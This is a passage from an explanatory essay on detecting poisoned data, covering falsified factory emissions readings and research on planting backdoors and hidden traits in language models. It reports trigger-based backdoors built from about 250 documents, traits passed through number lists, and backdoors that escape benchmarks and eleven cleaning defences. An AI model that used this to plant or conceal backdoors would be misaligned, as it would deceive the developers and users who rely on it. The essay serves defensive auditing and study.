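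They also found that a lower alarm threshold made poisoning harder, and in some cases impossible. Judging longer stretches of data at once also made it harder, and lowered the detector's ordinary score by only a few per cent. In a test on artificial signals, poisoning took 62 poisoned samples when a detector for short stretches ran alongside one for longer stretches, compared with 8 and 5 for the two detectors separately.

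With little extra work, a regulator can freeze one copy of the detector, retrain another every month, and run both on each new batch. If the retrained copy accepts a batch that the frozen copy rejects, either the factory has really changed or somebody has been manipulating the data to shift the baseline. A visit with the portable analyser can show which, and the regulator should replace the frozen copy only after that. The regulator should also check the data used to train the frozen copy against an independent measurement, because a detector trained on false data will keep accepting similar data.

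### After a confirmed compromise

Suppose a technician discovers on 20 August that somebody has lowered the coefficient at factory 41. The settings history is missing, and changepoint dating puts the change around 14 April. Because that date is an estimate, the regulator should treat readings as suspect from the last time independent evidence confirmed them. If that was a test on 9 April that released gas into the chimney flow, the suspect period up to 20 August is 133 days, or 3,192 hourly rows.

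The regulator then has to find everything that used those rows. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of which data went into a model and where they came from. In practice, each training run should save a list of its batch numbers, and each released model should carry the number of its training run. With monthly retraining on the first of the month, the search would look like this:

| What used the suspect rows | What to do |
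|---|---|
| Models trained on 1 May, 1 June, 1 July and 1 August | Withdraw them and go back to the model of 1 April |
| Monthly averages and other tables computed from the rows | Compute them again |
| Detectors and limits that learned "normal" from the rows | Train them again on data from before 9 April |
| Other models trained on the withdrawn models' answers | Trace and retrain them too |
| Warnings and permits based on the withdrawn models | Review them, starting with factory 41 |

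If the regulator cleans the training set but forgets to update the detectors, the detectors may flag the factory's first genuine readings as abnormal and quarantine them.

The search should also cover the other factories that factory 41's contractor serviced. There may be twenty of them, and their batches passed the same checks that failed to catch factory 41's. The regulator can move those batches back into quarantine while it tests a few of the analysers.

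The regulator may be able to recover some of the rows. If the raw signals are intact and signed, it can multiply them by the correct coefficient. If somebody could also have altered the signals, it is safer to leave the rows out. Either way, the regulator should keep a locked copy of the false data as evidence and to test its checks later.

Going back to the April model is quick, but that model wasn't trained on any data from the summer, so the regulator has to retrain on the cleaned data. The 250 documents are a good reason for the developer of a large model to retrain too, even if the false data were a tiny share of the total, at least when someone placed the data deliberately. Further training on sound data might weaken a backdoor, but confirming that it is gone is hard without knowing the trigger.

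Before releasing the new model, the regulator should test it on independent measurements from factory 41, including the hours when the manager had the most to hide. It can also run the withdrawn August model on the same measurements and, where the two models' results differ, check the August model's decisions first.

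## What can no test of the data detect?

The false readings from factory 41 passed every check for four months. A more sensitive test might have caught them sooner, but some false records would pass any test of the data, because an honest source could have produced an identical file.

The regulator faced a small case of this problem in April, when a lowered coefficient and a uniformly cleaner process would have given the same readings. In *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) proved more generally that if the auditor doesn't know how a system and its sensors work, a poisoned dataset can be identical to an honest dataset from a different system.

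### One file from two factories

Engineers can design a controller, the program that adjusts a machine while it runs, directly from a record of the machine's inputs and sensor readings, without working out the physics first. Shinohara and colleagues study what engineers can still know if somebody may have altered part of that record.

One sensor is enough to show how the proof works. Let u be the fuel that a furnace burns in hour k, x the concentration in its chimney, and y the signal that the sensor records:

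x(k+1) = a × x(k) + b × u(k)

y(k) = c × x(k)

The constant c is the sensor's sensitivity. The auditor has the records of u and y but doesn't know a, b or c.

Suppose two factories have identical furnaces and burn the same fuel, so their concentrations are the same. Factory A has a sensor with c = 0.5 and reports honestly. Factory B has a sensor with c = 1, and somebody halves every stored reading. The numbers below are invented, with a = 0.5 and b = 10.

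| Hour | Fuel | Concentration | A: honest record | B: true signal | B: record after halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 2 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 3 | 1 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

A detector is any rule that labels a file "attack" or "no attack". Both factories supply the same file, so the detector gives both the same label. Only factory B has an attack, so either label is wrong for one of the factories. More computing power doesn't help, and neither does using random numbers, because the detector would still have the same chance of raising an alarm for both factories.

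The theorem assumes readings without noise, but noise wouldn't help the auditor. Halving a noisy signal also halves the noise, so the result looks like the output of an honest sensor with half the sensitivity and half the noise.

Adding sensors doesn't solve the problem by itself either. In the general proof, the attacker subtracts a multiple of one sensor's readings from another's, and the altered readings match those from an honest system whose second sensor responds differently. An auditor can spot a bad thermometer among three in a field only because the auditor knows that all three measure the same temperature. Shinohara and colleagues show that without this kind of knowledge, even a firm limit on how many sensors the attacker controls doesn't help.

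They also prove that unprotected records add nothing to a worst-case guarantee. Any system that fits the protected records will also fit the unprotected ones, if one assumes a suitable attack. A designer who needs a guarantee against every attack can therefore do no better than to ignore the unprotected records. (Most unprotected records are presumably honest, and somebody who can live without a guarantee may still want to use them.)

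### What the auditor would have to know

The theorem assumes a linear system whose rules stay fixed, an attacker who knows everything about it, and at least one sensor whose stored readings the attacker can change at will. Shinohara and colleagues call such an attacker unrealistic, but halving a column takes hardly any knowledge. The attacker at factory B mainly needs access to the whole record, because if the halving starts in the third week, the signal suddenly drops by half for the same amount of fuel, and the auditor has a date to investigate.

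Outside knowledge can make detection possible again:

| What the auditor knows | How it exposes the halving |
|---|---|
| How the sensors relate to each other | Two sensors with equal sensitivity on one chimney should agree. If the attacker reaches only one, they differ. |
| That some records are out of the attacker's reach | The auditor predicts the doubtful readings from the protected ones, using a relation learned from clean measurements. |
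| That one period is clean | The relation between fuel and signal in that period doesn't fit the rest of the record. |

A short period of trusted readings is much more useful than knowing the sensitivity of a single sensor. In this noise-free example, three trusted readings in a row are enough to work out that a unit of fuel adds 10 to the signal. In the stored record, it adds only 5, so somebody altered the record, unless the furnace or sensor has changed since. The sensor's sensitivity alone wouldn't be enough to show this, because a furnace that emits half as much per unit of fuel would also explain factory B's file.

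Shinohara and colleagues used this idea to repair poisoned data in a simulation of a pendulum balanced on a moving cart. The sensors measured the cart's position, the pendulum's angle and the cart's speed, and only the speed record was unprotected. The attacker subtracted the position from the speed in all 120 stored rows. A standard controller that used the altered record became unstable in all 20 trials. One that ignored the speed record followed its target but broke the speed limit.

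The new method also starts by ignoring the speed record. It adds a tiny random push to the cart, much like the random heater pattern that exposes a replayed temperature signal. From live measurements, it learns how to calculate the speed from the other readings, then works out what the stored speeds should have been. The difference between the calculated and stored speeds is the attack, and once this was removed, the controller stayed within all its limits.

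The regulator could try the same at factory 41. It would install a trusted analyser now, learn how nitrogen oxides depend on fuel and airflow, and apply that relationship to April's fuel records. This would work only if those records are sound and the furnace hasn't changed. Noise would also make the reconstruction approximate, and Shinohara and colleagues leave the noisy case to future work.

### 250 documents

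Poisoned data can also differ from honest data and still go undetected, because there is so little of it. The best-known evidence is the experiment with 250 malicious documents that Banerjee and Aarne cite. For that experiment, Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text.

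They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They wanted each model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured success by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably broken down.

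The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

Larger models learn from fewer examples, which might have offset the effect of their extra clean text. The additional runs help to separate the two effects by varying the amount of text at a fixed model size. The backdoor worked about equally well whether the model had seen half or twice the usual amount.

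It is a simple backdoor, though, and much easier to notice than one that makes a model write slightly insecure code. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether it survives post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Work from 2026 gives a mixed answer:

- **A backdoor with a trigger survived.** In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors planted during the first stage of training were still there after clean post-training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The poison made up 0.1 per cent of the data, a share about 600 times as large as in Souly and colleagues' largest model. One of the two ways of writing the poison worked much less well.
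- **A general preference mostly faded.** *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models trained on planted discussion comments that favoured a particular entity. After post-training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent.

The difference may arise because post-training examples can contradict a general preference but are unlikely to contain a secret trigger. The poisoned models in the backdoor experiment also scored within one percentage point of clean ones on standard benchmarks, so ordinary testing would not have revealed them.

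### Twelve million checks

By the formula for random checks, finding at least one of 250 poisoned documents among a billion with 95 per cent probability takes about

3 / (250 / 1,000,000,000) = 12 million checks

At a minute each, 12 million checks would take 200,000 hours, or roughly a hundred years of full-time work. Banerjee and Aarne point out that sampling and manual inspection become harder as training sets grow. If the attacker still needs only 250 documents, a set of ten billion documents requires 120 million checks.

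The calculation understates how easily crude poison can be found, because a program can scan all billion documents and would easily find passages of gibberish. Random checks matter for poison that only a careful reader would recognise. A program that looks for subtler signs and wrongly flags one sound document in 1,000 would produce a million false alarms.

Finding a single poisoned document may be enough, because a search for its trigger phrase would turn up the others. Knowing where documents came from also reduces the number to check. If the auditor has good reason to trust the source of 99 per cent of the documents, ten million remain, and checking 120,000 of them will do. That is still a lot of reading, but a company that spends millions on a training run could pay for it.

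### Can clean data outnumber the poison?

The NSA guidance's remedy is to outnumber a few poisoned examples with sound ones, which can be slightly altered copies of existing data.

The largest model in the experiment trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet it learned the backdoor just as well from 250 documents. Souly and colleagues found the same in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely reduced the backdoor's success, presumably because the extra examples didn't contain the trigger and so didn't train the model to ignore it.

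Clean data had more effect when it came after the poison. In another experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The rate depended on how the team had mixed in the poison, but they had too few cases to say why. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on both its size and how far training has progressed.

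I would therefore not rely on outnumbering poisoned examples with sound ones to prevent a backdoor with a trigger. This may work better against poison that shifts a model's general behaviour in one direction, because sound examples can counteract that shift.

### Traits hidden in numbers

Model-written text gives an auditor another kind of trouble. It gets into training sets because annotators use chatbots without permission, or because developers generate it on purpose. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that such data can pass on a trait that no reader would find in it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

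1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student then names cats more often than before. *Nature* published the study in 2026. According to a press release from Nature Asia, the mechanism is unclear, and it remains uncertain whether traits more complex than favourite animals and trees would pass in the same way.

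The effect is real but easy to lose. Nief and colleagues studied LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. The trait passed best when the addition was of medium size, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. A student that had learned from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training. Without a system prompt, the figure was 13 per cent. (Before training it was 9.)

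*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the original finding with other models, but one of them, Ministral, showed essentially no effect for any trait.

A developer who buys data has the most reason to care whether the trait can pass between different models, since the supplier may have used any model. The results conflict. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer through numbers between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student trained on a million number lists from a Qwen model that favoured cats named cats in a few per cent of its answers, compared with none in 1,000 before training. A Qwen student did so in 57 to 80 per cent. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that a trait can pass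 between a teacher and student that differ in starting parameters, training text, size and architecture, though sometimes in only one direction. Its models had not yet gone through post-training.

Ordinary text seems to carry traits between models more easily than numbers do. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model answer everyday requests while favouring a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom, then removed every answer that appeared to refer to the target. Student models from several other families still picked up the preference, while students trained on clean answers hardly showed it.

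They then tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, and none reliably stopped the transfer. In one, a different model rewrote every answer. In another, a model that had been told exactly how the attack worked filtered the data. Tests of the finished student sometimes exposed the preference, but they were less effective when the student showed it only after a password.

In most of these tests, the biased teacher had written the whole dataset. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, the effect depended on the share of poisoned data, whereas in Souly and colleagues' work it depended on the number of poisoned examples. A set with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. The NSA's advice to add sound data is therefore probably good against this kind of poison.

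Eleven failed defences don't prove that detection is impossible. One was a classifier that learned from labelled examples to sort answers into five groups, one clean and four biased towards different targets. It was right about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. That is far too inaccurate for removing biased answers one by one. Over 10,000 answers, though, a gap of ten percentage points is about 25 times the standard error, so the datasets differ in a way that an auditor with suitable examples could detect.

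An auditor seldom has such examples. It is easier to require the supplier to record the model, version and instructions used to write each answer. The developer can then generate some answers with the same model under neutral instructions, train one small student model on those and another on the supplier's answers, and compare how the two students behave.

### Real attackers have less to work with

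Shinohara and colleagues proved that an undetectable attack exists, but their theorem doesn't show that most attacks are undetectable. In practice, people who cheat are often careless, like the staff in Shenzhen who left their coefficient changes in the settings history.

Real attackers are also limited in what they can control. To stay hidden, the attacker at factory B has to alter every stored row and prevent anyone from ever taking even a few trusted measurements of the same furnace. The attacker must do this without knowing what the auditor will check next year, perhaps with methods that didn't exist when the attacker chose the false data.

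*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor trigger cannot work like a digital signature when its rule enters the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. With a signature-like trigger, only the attacker could produce valid triggers, and nobody could work out the rule from examples. But the model has to learn the rule from the poisoned examples, so a defender with access to the model's internals and as many labelled trigger examples as the attacker used can learn it too. In experiments on language models, no backdoor was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to recover.

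The result is less reassuring for an auditor who hasn't found any poisoned examples yet. Kaneko's defender starts with a collection of triggers, and the hard part is finding triggers in a billion documents.

### A proof that detection works

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that if an attack on a labelled dataset works well enough, a statistical test can detect it, however the attacker chose the poison. This appears to contradict the impossibility result.

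Suppose an attacker adds a small coloured square to some pictures of fighter jets and relabels them "passenger jet". The auditor has a dataset known to be clean and a suspect one, and trains a model on each. For a new picture, the auditor gives every possible label a p-value, which is the share of known examples that fit their labels as badly as this picture fits that one, or worse. Labels with p-values above a threshold, say 5 per cent, count as plausible. For a jet with a coloured square, the p-values might be:

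| Label | Model trained on clean data | Model trained on suspect data |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter jet | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Passenger jet | 0.02 | 0.70 |

The test flags a picture when the clean model and the suspect model have no plausible label in common, as when the only plausible label is "fighter jet" under the clean model and "passenger jet" under the suspect one.

Such a mismatch should be rare for honest data. If the two datasets are honest and independent, each model's set of plausible labels includes the true one at least 95 per cent of the time. Both sets include it at least 0.95², or about 90 per cent, of the time, so the test flags at most about 10 per cent of honest pictures. An effective attack causes a mismatch whenever the trigger appears.

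This proof depends heavily on its definition of "effective". Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective only if the attacker's label is implausible under the clean model and every other label is implausible under the poisoned model. The two models then have no plausible label in common. The theorem doesn't cover a weaker attack that only makes the false label a little more likely.

They found the same pattern when they poisoned different shares of a standard set of small photographs, then ran the test on 500 clean and 500 poisoned pictures that the models had not seen.

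| Share of training pictures poisoned | Attack succeeds | Poisoned pictures missed | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 69% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

The test missed few poisoned pictures when the attack was nearly certain to work. In the top row, where the attack still succeeded more than two thirds of the time, the test missed almost half of them. On a subtler attack that makes tiny changes to pictures without changing their labels, the test missed 9 per cent of poisoned pictures and flagged 3 per cent of clean ones.

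This result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the auditor starts with different knowledge. Both theorems allow an attacker with unlimited computing power, but Esfandiari and colleagues give the auditor a dataset known to be clean, which the auditor of factories A and B lacks. Other detectors also rely on data known to be clean. *SCR* (2026), a method for finding poisoned pictures, assumes a small set of clean, correctly labelled examples.

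The positive theorem also assumes that the possible labels form a fixed list and that the data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the records would not change their statistical behaviour. Hourly chimney readings meet neither condition, because they are numbers and their order matters. Inspectors' labels of "working" and "not working" come closer, if the regulator has some that it trusts. Even then, new kinds of treatment equipment could set off the test without any attack, because the clean labels would no longer represent the factories. For a language model's training text, nobody has a clean copy of the web to use as a comparison.

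Esfandiari and colleagues don't know how much clean data their test needs, and they ask whether some attacks are provably undetectable without any. The halved readings at factory B show that some attacks are undetectable without clean data when the records describe an unknown system.
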